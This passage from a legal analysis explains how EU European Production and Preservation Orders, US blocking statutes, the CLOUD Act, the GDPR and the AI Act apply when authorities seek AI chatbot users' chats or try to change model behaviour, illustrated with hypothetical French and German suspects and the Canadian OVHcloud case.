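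The preamble's other examples support covering services like ChatGPT. They include gaming and gambling platforms, and storage is hardly more central to an online casino than to ChatGPT. One sentence in the preamble can't be read literally, because it would then exclude any service whose users communicate only with the provider. Ordinary cloud storage is such a service, and the preamble expressly covers it.

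The Regulation doesn't mention AI. *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, lists AI chatbots among the covered services but calls the definition unclear and recommends deciding case by case. It also loosely paraphrases the test as whether storing or processing data is a defining part of the service, which makes coverage look easier to establish than it is. In a presentation to industry, Ireland's Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration (2025) gave telecoms companies, platforms, online marketplaces and domain registries as examples, but not chatbots.

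The rules probably cover a chatbot that saves chat histories, but its provider may not know until it receives an order. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that nobody notifies companies in advance that the rules apply to them. If OpenAI Ireland refused an order on the ground that the rules didn't cover its chatbot, the Irish enforcing authority would have to decide, so the first ruling on chatbots could well come from Ireland.

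ChatGPT's feature for messages between users falls into the first group, which has no storage condition. But an order can only seek data that belongs to a covered service, so it might cover those messages but not chats with the model.

The case for coverage is much weaker for a programming interface that answers a prompt and keeps nothing. The service doesn't include storage, and the provider would have nothing to produce. Some providers keep logs for a few weeks to look for abuse, but for their own purposes and not on the user's behalf. If a customer uses the interface to build an app that saves people's chats, the judge can send an order to the customer, provided the app is itself a covered service.

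Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop. The developer never receives those chats, so French police would have to seize the laptop to get them. The website that distributed the model is probably covered as a hosting service, but it could reveal little beyond who downloaded what. A company that runs the same model as an online chatbot with saved histories is in the same position as OpenAI.

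The rules also apply to companies based outside the EU. A provider is covered if it has an establishment in the EU, a significant number of users there, or a service aimed at a member state, for example through local advertising or prices in the local currency. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. Orders cover only data from services offered in the EU, so a French judge could not use one to get the Recife suspect's chats.

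### A French order for a German resident's chats

Suppose the Lyon investigators find a second suspect, a man living in Stuttgart who seems to have helped write the fraudulent letters. An investigating judge in Lyon wants 30 days of his ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI Ireland provides him with the service, and we can assume that the company is the EU addressee and that the Regulation covers ChatGPT.

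The prosecutor may draft the order, but a judge must issue or approve it because it covers content. The judge has to find it necessary and proportionate, and French law must allow the same order in a similar domestic case. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country that issues the order, and fraud carries five in France. Terrorism offences qualify whatever the sentence, as do payment fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse if the offender used a computer system. If the judge wanted only the man's account details, the offence could be any crime.

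The order must state the type of data and the period. It must also name the user or give a unique identifier such as a login, unless its only purpose is to identify someone. This exception might allow a search like the American one for the Sherlock Holmes prompt, if the police had a letter but no suspect. However, the Regulation's special category for identifying users mentions only IP addresses and similar technical data, so a provider could argue that it doesn't have to search everyone's conversations to find the user.

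Some customers get more protection. If the man wrote the chats at work, on a system his employer controls, the judge should normally ask the employer for them, but can go straight to the provider if asking the employer might harm the investigation. A French judge can't use these orders for data that a provider stores for a German public authority. The judge can generally order a provider to hand over content from a law firm's AI system only if the lawyer lives in France, if approaching the lawyer might harm the investigation, or if someone has lawfully waived the privilege.

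### What the provider and the Irish authority see

The judge sends OpenAI Ireland a certificate, translated if necessary, but not the order itself. The certificate identifies the judge, the account, the data, the period and the French criminal provision. It omits the summary of the case and the judge's reasons for thinking the order necessary and proportionate. The company would learn that this is a fraud investigation but not what the man allegedly did. Its lawyers could spot a missing signature or an account that doesn't exist, but they couldn't tell whether the evidence was weak, and Salgado and colleagues warn that they may miss legal and procedural defects too.

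Because the man lives outside France, the judge must send the certificate to the Irish enforcing authority at the same time as to the company. The authority's copy also includes the reasons and the case summary. The judge doesn't have to notify Germany, because the Regulation requires notice only to the enforcing authority, in the country where the addressee is. Orrick suggests, however, that the user's own country may be notified. Under the Regulation, a German resident's protection against a French judge therefore depends on officials in Ireland.

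France doesn't have to notify Ireland of an order for account details, or for an IP address sought only to identify a user. It also doesn't have to notify Ireland of an order for chats if the judge has reasonable grounds to believe that the crime took place in France and that the user lives there. The original Lyon suspect meets both conditions, so the Irish authorities would not hear about the order for his chats unless OpenAI Ireland objected or refused. An identity card or official registration is good evidence of residence, and a bank account or a registered vehicle can help, but a stay in a holiday home is not enough. If the suspect moves to Stuttgart the day after the judge issues the order, the judge still doesn't have to notify Ireland.

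### Ten days to object

OpenAI Ireland must preserve the chats as soon as it gets the certificate, but it may not send them yet. The Irish authority has ten days to assess the order. If the authority approves early, the company must send the chats as soon as possible. If the authority does nothing, the company must send them at the end of the tenth day.

The authority can refuse on four grounds. The first is that Irish law protects the data through an immunity, a privilege or a rule on press freedom. The second is that a court has already given a final judgment on the man for the same offence. The third is that the order would, in exceptional circumstances, cause a "manifest breach" of a fundamental right. The fourth is that the conduct is not a crime in Ireland, but this ground doesn't apply if the offence belongs to a category listed in an annex and carries a maximum sentence of at least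 three years in France.

None of these grounds refers to German law. If the man were a journalist and German law protected his sources more strongly than French or Irish law does, he would have to argue that the order breached his fundamental rights under EU law. Before refusing, the Irish authority must discuss the problem with the French judge, who may narrow the order. The Irish authority can also allow only some of the chats to be handed over, or attach conditions to their use.

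OpenAI Ireland has fewer grounds to object. It can report that the certificate is incomplete or plainly wrong, that it lawfully deleted the chats before the order arrived, or that the data may be privileged. It can also object that disclosure would break the law of a non-EU country. If the judge still wants to maintain the order after that objection, a French court reviews it.

If nobody objects, the chats go directly to the French authorities. OpenAI Ireland can claim its costs only if France pays them for similar domestic orders. The judge must then tell the man that France has obtained his data and how he can challenge this, although French law may allow a delay to protect the investigation. The company must keep the certificate confidential, which probably stops OpenAI from following its usual policy of warning users before it discloses their data.

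The man can challenge the order's legality, necessity and proportionality, but only in a French court. As a suspect, he can do this during the criminal case. The Regulation requires the court to respect his defence rights when it assesses the evidence, but doesn't require it to exclude chats that the judge obtained wrongly. His lawyer can also ask the French authorities to issue an order for evidence that might help him, which the US–Brazil treaty doesn't allow a defendant to do.

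### The eight-hour emergency route

Suppose instead that French police learn that a man in Stuttgart has used ChatGPT to plan a bombing in Strasbourg that evening. If there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, OpenAI Ireland must produce the chats without undue delay and within eight hours. An attack on infrastructure such as a power grid also qualifies if it would put people in similar danger.

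The French authorities still notify Ireland, but the company doesn't wait for a reply. The Irish authority has 96 hours to object to the use of the data or set conditions. If it does, France must delete the chats, restrict their use or respect the conditions. The French police will probably have read the chats by then, so deletion may keep a conversation out of a trial, but investigators can still remember what it said.

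| French order sent to OpenAI Ireland | Notice to Ireland | Deadline for the data | Irish review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | No | 10 days | Only if France asks Ireland to enforce |
| Chats, French resident, crime in France | No | 10 days | Only if France asks Ireland to enforce |
| Chats, German resident | Yes | End of day 10, or earlier if Ireland approves | 10 days, before disclosure |
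| Chats, German resident, emergency | Yes | 8 hours | 96 hours, usually after disclosure |

A judge has to approve an order for chats, even in an emergency. Police can demand account details or an IP address to identify a user without prior approval in an emergency, but only if they can't get approval in time and their national law allows this in domestic cases. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If it isn't granted, they must delete the data or restrict its use.

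The eight hours also run at night and at weekends. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) advises American providers to set up a round-the-clock procedure for these orders. If the addressee doesn't respond in time, the French authorities can send the certificate to any other establishment the company has in the EU, so a small sales office in Milan might receive it.

### What the orders cannot do

An order covers only stored data, so the judge can't require OpenAI to send the police the Stuttgart suspect's new prompts as he types them, as a British interception order might. The judge could apparently issue another order a month later, but it would need fresh approval and reasons.

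The Regulation also creates no general duty to keep data. A provider can offer zero retention or delete old chats on schedule, and it doesn't have to recover a conversation it lawfully deleted before the order arrived.

Authorities can issue orders only for criminal proceedings about a specific offence that has already taken place, or to find certain convicted people who have fled. A French judge can't issue one to help with another country's investigation, so asking a colleague in Lyon wouldn't help the Recife prosecutor.

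### Preservation orders

If the judge isn't ready to demand the chats, a *European Preservation Order* can stop the provider from deleting them. A prosecutor can issue one for any crime, without a judge and without notifying the enforcing authority. The provider keeps the data for 60 days, and the issuing authority can add another 30.

This period is shorter than the American limit, but preservation can last longer in practice. If the French authorities confirm before the period ends that they have issued a request for the data, either through another European order or through ordinary mutual legal assistance, the provider must keep the data for as long as needed to carry out that request. The data would therefore stay preserved through a slow treaty procedure, whereas in the Recife case the preservation could expire first.

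### Refusal and penalties

If OpenAI Ireland ignored the order, the French judge would ask the Irish authority to enforce it. The authority has five working days to decide whether to recognise the order. It can decline if, for example, no judge approved the order, the offence isn't serious enough, the service isn't covered or the data is privileged. It can also decline if a manifest breach of fundamental rights is clear from the certificate itself. The company can raise any of these objections except the last.

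Ireland would first learn of the original Lyon suspect's case at this stage, because his order required no notice. It could not then object that his conduct would be legal in Ireland, since that ground exists only for orders of which Ireland was notified. A French hate speech case could therefore succeed even if Irish law allowed the speech, unlike the Brazilian case, which failed in the United States.

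If the company still refuses after the authority has confirmed the order, it faces a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be up to €400 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The authority has to consider how serious and deliberate the breach was, whether the company has done this before and what it can afford. The company can challenge the fine in court. The provider and the addressee are each liable for the full amount, and Judge-Raza notes that neither can use poor communication with the other as an excuse.

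A company that obeys a bad order in good faith is generally protected from claims by the user, but it must still follow data protection law. The cheapest policy for most providers is to comply with any certificate that looks valid.

### The first months

Most member states missed the 18 February 2026 deadline for passing the national laws that the Directive requires. On 27 March the European Commission sent letters opening proceedings against 22 of them, according to MLex's *Failure to implement e-Evidence Directive prompts warnings to 22 EU countries* (2026). The list in *EC Takes Action Against Bulgaria over Access to Corporate Public Information*, published by Bulgaria's news agency BTA, includes France and Ireland but not Germany. The letters are only the first step in a procedure that can end in the EU's Court of Justice.

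The Regulation applies directly whether or not a national parliament has acted, so providers can't rely on the delay. But in June Salgado and colleagues warned that a judge might not know where to send an order if the provider had not yet named an addressee under national law.

Ireland passed its *Criminal Justice (International Cooperation on Electronic Evidence and Other Matters) Act 2026* on 15 July, five weeks before the rules applied. The Act created an Office of the Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation, provided for financial penalties and gave companies a right of appeal. Matheson's *Ireland at the Centre of the e-Evidence Package* gives 18 August as the deadline for existing providers to register an addressee. Companies that enter the market later have six months.

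Ireland matters because American technology companies tend to put their European headquarters in Dublin. The justice minister has said more than 600 providers could name an addressee in Ireland, according to Irish Legal News' *Hundreds of Irish businesses within scope of new EU e-evidence rules*. *International cooperation on electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* (McLaughlin, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, reports a forecast of over 300,000 orders a year to providers in Ireland. That is roughly the number of requests EU authorities sent to a sample of large providers worldwide in 2024, so the forecast seems to assume that many of these requests will move to the new system.

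AI companies still receive few government requests and will probably account for a small part of the total at first. But the new rules could quickly raise the number they receive, because a prosecutor who learns to send a certificate to Google can send almost the same form to OpenAI.

Certificates and data are supposed to travel through a secure network that links national systems, but Judge-Raza reports that the Commission has acknowledged uneven readiness and that providers may have to use temporary channels and other workarounds. The network also limits the size of a transfer, according to *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours* (Handsche, 2026). Years of chats with images and uploaded files could exceed that limit, and the authorities would then have to arrange another secure way to receive them.

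Eurojust has opened an e-Evidence Hub to help prosecutors and judges. The hub can advise whether a request is feasible, help draft certificates and bring the issuing and enforcing authorities together if they disagree. Eurojust is also building contacts with providers, which could be useful for AI companies whose records many prosecutors have never requested.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (25 September 2026) reports that authorities have begun to use the orders, but it cites no case. As of early December, no court ruling on the Regulation or order to an AI provider seems to have become public. Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026) reports that specialist prosecutors and judges met in late November to discuss how they were adapting.

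The Commission need not publish the first official figures until 30 June 2028. Member states have had to collect statistics since August, including how many orders the enforcing authorities refuse and why, but the Commission's duty to publish figures each year begins only after August 2027. Providers may release their own numbers sooner.

### The dispute over rights

A parliamentary committee scrutinising the Irish legislation objected that the scheme gives providers too few safeguards and incentives to consider users' rights. McLaughlin reports that an academic who advised the committee agreed. Others complained that it was unclear how the state and the companies would handle requests.

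The text supports much of this criticism. The company that holds the chats never sees the summary of the case and risks a large fine if it refuses. The Irish authority sees the summary only in some cases, and the user normally learns of the order after the company has handed over the data. Under the older procedure, an Irish District Court had to make the order before a provider handed over evidence for another EU country, but now a provider may have to do so without any Irish decision.

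Supporters answer that the old arrangements were slow, and that the voluntary cooperation authorities used to avoid them was worse. The European Commission found that direct requests to companies were unreliable and opaque, and made it hard to hold anyone accountable, because every company applied its own policy. The Regulation replaces that discretion with common deadlines, approval by a judge or prosecutor, and a right to challenge the order. A supporter quoted by Irish Legal News adds that fast access can be critical when lives are at risk. The industry group Technology Ireland (2026) also welcomed the rules and asked every member state to adopt them quickly, understandably, since one procedure is cheaper for its members than 26 different ones.

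The supporters' reply is convincing for account details, which companies often gave to foreign police under their own policies. It is less convincing for chats, because the Regulation removes a court's decision in the provider's country, not just a delay. Supporters would say that a French judge can protect rights as well as an Irish one, and the scheme depends on this mutual trust.

Trust is harder to justify where a member state's courts are not independent. The Regulation lets the enforcing authority consider formal EU warnings about a country's judiciary, such as the one the European Parliament issued about Hungary in 2018. But a general warning isn't enough to refuse an order. The authority must find substantial grounds to believe that the particular person risks an unfair trial. It normally has ten days to decide, based on a short summary of the case.

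Whether officials can do that properly depends partly on staffing. The Irish office expects to have 150 staff by 2028, but it has had to handle orders since August 2026. If it falls behind, the ten days will pass and the provider will have to send the chats.

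## What happens when one country orders disclosure and another forbids it?

If the Irish authority doesn't object within its ten days, OpenAI Ireland has to send the Stuttgart suspect's chats to Lyon, but its lawyers should first check whether US law allows that. Judge-Raza advises American providers to make this check part of their procedure for EU orders, because a valid order doesn't make the disclosure lawful in the United States. An American warrant for the same chats could likewise require OpenAI to break EU data protection law.

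A French judge's demand to read a user's chats can conflict with US law, but many other requests do not. The judge can demand account details, which the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give to foreign authorities, or have the chats preserved, which discloses nothing.

### Does an Irish subsidiary escape the American ban?

The Act has no exception for a European Production Order. If the Act covers chatbots, an American company would violate it by sending a user's chats to a French judge. But the Stuttgart suspect's contract is with an Irish company, and an American statute may not govern what that company does in Dublin.

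No court seems to have decided this. The Irish company's best argument is that American statutes are presumed to apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The appeals court relied on that presumption in the Microsoft case. By the same reasoning, the Act doesn't forbid an Irish company to copy chats from a server in Dublin and send them to Lyon, because none of that happens in the United States. The Microsoft ruling no longer binds anyone, but the provision Congress passed in response covers only a provider's duty to preserve and disclose data, not the ban on disclosure, so the company can still make this argument. OpenAI's policy is at least consistent with it, since the Irish company asks Irish police for an Irish judicial order and does not send them to Washington.

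The argument is much weaker if the American parent controls the systems. Suppose the chats are on a server in Virginia and only engineers in San Francisco can search them. OpenAI Ireland would have to ask its parent to extract the chats, and an American judge could reasonably conclude that the parent was disclosing them to France through its subsidiary. If the server were in Frankfurt but the engineers were in San Francisco, the judge's decision would be harder to predict.

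The same control exposes the parent to American warrants for European chats, so an Irish company that really ran its own systems would have a good chance of avoiding both problems. But that separation would be expensive and would make ChatGPT harder to run as one worldwide service.

### American warrants and Article 48

Suppose the FBI is investigating the Stuttgart man for defrauding pensioners in Ohio and serves a warrant on OpenAI's American company. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The United States has such a treaty with Ireland, but the FBI hasn't used it in this case.

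Article 48 allows transfers on other lawful grounds. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* lists some, including the user's informed consent and "important reasons of public interest". A suspect is unlikely to consent, and the public interest must be one that EU or national law recognises, so the American interest in solving a crime is not enough. Disclosure to protect someone's life is easier to justify, for example if police are looking for an abducted child. In a brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission argued that a foreign court order does not by itself make a transfer lawful. European data protection authorities have since interpreted the exceptions narrowly, according to Propp.

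The two blocking rules differ, as DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) explains. Article 48 is more flexible than the American ban because it only prevents a foreign order from authorizing disclosure by itself, rather than banning disclosure outright. But it applies to all personal data, including account details. It matters most when the data are still in the EU.

The EU has extended the same idea to non-personal data in the cloud, such as machine readings a factory has uploaded for a model to analyse. Where no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if that country's legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and a court there can hear the provider's objection.

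### How a provider objects to an EU order

Article 17 of the e-evidence Regulation gives OpenAI Ireland ten days from receiving the certificate to file a reasoned objection. The company must explain which American law applies and what that law forbids. It can't object merely because the data are in the United States or because American procedure differs. If the French judge still wants the chats, a French court must review the order. The order is on hold in the meantime, though the company should keep the chats.

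The French court first decides whether there is a real conflict. To do so, it would have to work out whether the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot and whether it binds an Irish company, before any American court has settled either question. If it finds no conflict, it upholds the order.

If it finds one, it weighs several factors:

- the interests that the American law protects, including fundamental rights and national security
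- how closely the case is connected to each country, judging by where the crime took place and by the residence and nationality of the suspect and victims
- how closely the provider is connected to the United States, for which the location of the data is not enough
- how serious the crime is and how urgently France needs the evidence
- what penalties the provider would face for complying

The Regulation gives particular weight to the first two, but doesn't specify how much. The Lyon court would probably uphold the order for the Stuttgart man's chats, because the victim and the crime are in France and the only connection to the United States is the company. It would have more reason to hesitate if the suspect were an American living in Chicago.

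The Regulation gives the court the final decision after this review. Salgado and colleagues, including Propp, describe it the same way, although Propp wrote in 2023 that the authority that issued the order makes that decision.

Experts at a DFRLab workshop in May 2026 thought the procedure sounded stronger than it was. They had no case law to draw on, and none seems to have appeared since. The official statistics may not help much either, because the categories that member states must report don't expressly include refusals based on American law. DFRLab wants the Commission to count these refusals separately.

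A more basic limit of the procedure is that a French court can't suspend an American statute. If the court upholds the order, OpenAI Ireland has no excuse under EU law for refusing to comply, but complying could still make it liable under US law.

### How a provider objects to an American warrant

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American court to quash or modify a demand for content that conflicts with foreign law. The provider normally has 14 days to do so. It must reasonably believe that the user is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

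To meet that last condition, a government must have a CLOUD Act agreement in force, and its own law must give providers a similar chance to object. At most, Britain and Australia qualify. OpenAI might be able to use the motion for the fraud suspect in Croydon, but not for the man in Stuttgart, because neither Germany nor the EU has an agreement.

Even for a British user, the court can quash the warrant only if disclosure would break British law and the interests of justice require quashing it. The judge considers much the same factors as a French court under Article 17, and also asks whether investigators could get the evidence in time in a less damaging way. While waiting for a decision, the provider must preserve the data but normally doesn't have to hand it over.

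For other countries' laws, the provider has to rely on *comity analysis*, an older common-law doctrine that Congress left in place, in which a court weighs its own state's interests against those of the foreign state. In the leading American case, *Aérospatiale* (1987), French aircraft manufacturers sued over a plane crash in Iowa argued that French law forbade them to give evidence directly to the other side. The Supreme Court held that a foreign statute does not take away an American court's power to order the production of evidence. A judge should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country stands to lose.

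*Aérospatiale* was a civil case, but American courts use similar factors in criminal investigations. The doctrine has no automatic pause like the one in Article 17, so a company that wants to wait for a ruling has to ask the judge for a stay.

### Who pays while the conflict lasts

The provider may be liable whether it refuses or complies. If OpenAI Ireland lost the Article 17 review and still refused, it would risk the Regulation's fine of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. If sending the chats broke the Stored Communications Act, the user could sue for damages, probably for far less. A company concerned only with money would therefore obey the French order. It might still refuse, because complying once would make it harder to cite American law against a less friendly government.

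An American warrant carries different risks. Refusing it can lead to contempt proceedings, while a transfer that violates the GDPR can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for routine transfers of users' data to the United States, but European regulators don't seem to have fined a company simply for obeying an American criminal warrant, so the American court is the more immediate threat.

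### Canada's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French company, is now facing criminal charges over a conflict of this kind. It sells cloud and AI services from more than 46 data centres, two of them in Canada. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary to produce subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses, whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. According to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer's account of the ruling, the police wanted the data for a national security investigation and did not ask for the content of any communications.

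The subsidiary replied that it didn't control the data. The parent argued that it had no physical presence in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. France supported the parent. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports, citing court documents, that the French economy ministry wrote twice to warn that direct disclosure would be illegal. The justice ministry promised to speed up a request if Canada used the official channel. OVHcloud had already secured the data.

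On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She found that the subsidiary had enough control, partly because it had helped police with a German IP address before. She also found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group ran data centres there and presented itself online as one global business. She accepted that the French blocking law applied but saw no real risk of prosecution. In her view, the police were free to choose between a treaty request and a domestic order, and national security outweighed comity.

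The lawyer behind privacylawyer.ca, who advises companies on such demands, thinks the decision is badly wrong. The "virtual presence" test comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 British Columbia case in which Craigslist had offered to hand over the data if police brought an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. He also objects that helping the police obtain data from a parent company doesn't prove control over it, and says subsidiaries will stop helping if courts treat past help as control.

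His criticism about control is persuasive, since a subsidiary usually can't give its parent orders. The judge had a better case for jurisdiction over the parent, because the group did business in Canada, but a website's marketing language is weak evidence of who can open a database. Her reason for not requiring a treaty request, that it could be slow, looks weak in hindsight. France had offered to hurry, and OVHcloud says the French authorities expected to finish within weeks. More than two years after the original order, the dispute was still going on.

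OVHcloud asked Ontario's Superior Court to review the decision and suspend the order, which required disclosure by 27 October 2025. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. It did not say there how the earlier challenge ended. The charges appear to be the latest stage of the case, and the companies intend to fight them. In Canada, failing to comply is an offence only if the company had no lawful excuse, so the trial court may have to decide whether the French prohibition was one.

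If higher courts accept the judge's reasoning, it could apply to a foreign AI company that sells a chatbot to Canadians, particularly if the company has an office in Canada. Canadian courts have already issued such orders against American platforms. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes one that required Snapchat to produce data that was stored in California and not accessible from Canada.

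Bill C-22, the surveillance bill now before Parliament, would create a separate procedure for courts to authorise police requests to foreign platforms for subscriber and transmission data, according to Geist (2026). OVHcloud could argue that Canada wouldn't need this procedure if ordinary production orders already reached foreign companies. Prosecutors could answer that the procedure adds to their existing powers.

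### French and Swiss blocking laws

France's 1968 blocking law forbids people and companies to give foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence, except through a treaty or similar channel. OVHcloud's lawyer told the Canadian court that those responsible could face six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation. France strengthened the law in 2022, but prosecutions are very rare. In the best-known case, French courts fined a lawyer €10,000 for seeking information for American litigation.

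Courts abroad have noticed how rarely France enforces its law. The Ontario judge relied on decisions that called it an "empty vessel", and *Aérospatiale* shows that American courts have long been willing to order production in spite of it. The lawyer at privacylawyer.ca replies, correctly, that a company has a legal duty to obey the law however often prosecutors enforce it. But judges weighing comity also consider what would happen to the company if it complied with the disclosure order, and that depends on enforcement. France could give its law more weight abroad by prosecuting more companies, but those companies would often be victims of a foreign court's order.

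A private chat may not count as economic or technical information, so the French law might not protect it. The law most clearly covers business records, such as an engineer's conversation with a chatbot about a new engine.

Switzerland's law is different because it protects the state's monopoly on official acts. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to carry out an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. Collecting evidence for a foreign prosecutor can count as such an act. In 2021 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Department of Justice.

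A credible threat of punishment helps a company argue for comity, but the company can still lose. In the early 1980s an American court fined the Swiss commodities trader Marc Rich & Co. $50,000 a day for withholding documents from a grand jury, and the fines continued after Swiss authorities seized papers to stop them leaving the country. Whether Article 271 applies also depends on where someone acts. It could restrain a provider's staff in Zurich, but it would give a Swiss ChatGPT user little protection if engineers in California or Dublin retrieved the chats.

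### The EU–US negotiations

The EU and the United States both have blocking rules, which give them a strong reason to negotiate. In 2019 the EU's member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate an agreement on electronic evidence. The member states wanted protection for sensitive data, limits on the scale of collection and a ban on using the data in American death penalty cases. Formal talks began that September.

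The talks continued on and off for about two years, then stopped while the EU finished its own e-evidence rules. They resumed in March 2023. Participants in DFRLab's May 2026 workshop said the talks had advanced substantially before the US administration changed in January 2025 but were now frozen. A meeting of EU and American justice and home affairs ministers planned for late June disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. That same month, Salgado and colleagues still described the agreement as "under negotiation", and the talks may formally remain open.

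Participants in a second workshop, on digital sovereignty, said trust had fallen so far mainly because of American demands in early 2026 to acquire or control Greenland. Many Europeans also thought the big American technology companies had aligned themselves with the US government. Others complained that Americans were supporting far-right parties in Europe and calling European online safety laws censorship. The last cause was a US Supreme Court ruling that made it easier for the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The EU had relied on the agency's independence when it approved commercial data transfers to the United States.

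These events explain European distrust better than they explain the freeze. Greenland became a crisis in 2026, a year after the change of administration that participants treated as the turning point. DFRLab thinks the main obstacle is probably a lack of American interest in a deal, not European doubts about accepting one. Its evidence comes from a small group speaking anonymously, and Microsoft, which would benefit from an agreement, paid for the paper and took part. But the participants, who included current and former officials, agreed that the remaining technical problems could be solved.

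### What an agreement would settle

An EU-US agreement could lift the American ban for qualifying EU orders. OpenAI Ireland could then send the Stuttgart suspect's chats to Lyon without having to determine whether engineers in Dublin or San Francisco controlled the server. For American orders, the agreement would serve as the international agreement that Article 48 calls for. If the EU and its members became qualifying governments under the CLOUD Act, providers could also use the statutory motion to challenge American warrants for European users' chats.

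It might not stop those warrants. Britain and Australia accepted that the United States could keep using its ordinary powers outside their agreements, and Propp doubts that either Washington or Brussels would give up such powers completely. He suggests a compromise based on the American treaty with Germany, under which investigators must try the treaty first and may use their own powers only if it takes too long. The two sides could also agree not to make unilateral demands for particularly sensitive data, such as government records.

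They would also have to decide whose data each side may seek. If an agreement protected everyone in the EU the way the British one protects Americans, it would give American investigators access to little data, because most users of European providers are presumably European. DFRLab's participants reported that similar limits in the British agreement seemed minor in the text but caused more difficulty in practice.

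It is also unclear whether the EU can sign a CLOUD Act agreement, because the Act refers to agreements with a "foreign government" and the EU is not a state. Propp thinks Congress's purpose is broad enough to include the EU, but the US government might still want each member state to sign separately. It insisted on that for the EU–US mutual legal assistance agreement, and the extra documents delayed that agreement by five years.

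The American government would also have to judge the human rights record of the countries that could use the agreement. The EU doesn't want outsiders to disqualify one of its members. But a deal that covered all of them equally would let courts in a country with a weakened judiciary send orders directly to American providers. Propp suggests the United States could keep a right to refuse individual orders on fundamental rights grounds, as EU countries can with each other. That would bring back some of the review that direct orders are meant to avoid.

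## Can a foreign government force a change in how a model behaves?

An EU–US agreement would make it easier for a judge in Lyon to read a user's chats, but it would not let her change what ChatGPT tells people. To stop ChatGPT from drafting letters like the fraudsters', she would need an order to change the model's behaviour, issued under some other law. The EU, Britain, China and India all have laws that can apply to how a model behaves, though few mention models directly.

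### How far the evidence channels stretch

Mutual legal assistance treaties often end their list of permitted help with a catch-all clause. The US–Brazil treaty lists testimony, documents, searches and forfeiture, then adds any other assistance that the law of the country receiving the request doesn't prohibit. It mentions preventing crime as well as investigating it, so the Recife prosecutor could argue that the treaty covers stopping ChatGPT from writing investment scams. But an American judge would need legal authority to order this, and § 3512, the statute on foreign requests, allows only orders that help to investigate or prosecute an offence.

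American courts can require technical assistance with a search. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. The order was unusually demanding, but it concerned only one phone and the evidence on it.

Live interception under a CLOUD Act agreement wouldn't change a chatbot's answers, since the provider would only be copying them.

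Investigators might also want a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The weights could be evidence if, for example, a developer had trained the model on child abuse images. A European Production Order normally has to identify a user, so it might cover a customized model that a suspect had trained in his own account, but not the general model behind ChatGPT. Even with a customized model, the police would get a copy and the original would keep running.

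Article 19 of the Budapest Convention requires members to let investigators remove data they find in a search or make it inaccessible, and Article 31 lets one member ask another to search for data and seize or secure it. The drafters had computer viruses and child abuse images in mind. If a model were illegal, perhaps because someone had built it to generate such images, a foreign request could lead the home state to disable it. But the home state would act under its own law, and it could not use this power to make a lawful model answer differently.

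### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the most direct power over models. The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many kinds of task, if their developer puts them on the EU market, even from outside the EU. The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", so the Commission's orders go to the developer, which may not be the company running the chatbot.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to document new models, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers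 of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office would normally start by requesting documents and information. If the answers were inadequate, or if it was investigating a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

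Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to meet its legal duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also demand measures to reduce it. The article calls these "requests", but in practice they are orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

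The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

These powers don't help the judge in Lyon much, because only the Commission can use them and one pair of fraudsters is not a systemic risk. A model that could run frauds against thousands of people without supervision might qualify as a systemic risk, and the Commission could then order the developer to reduce it. The developer would probably still have most of the say over whether to retrain the model or add a filter. As of early December 2026, no Article 93 order seems to have become public.

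### Data protection orders

European data protection authorities have interrupted AI services several times. The GDPR lets them restrict or ban the processing of personal data, and a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type.

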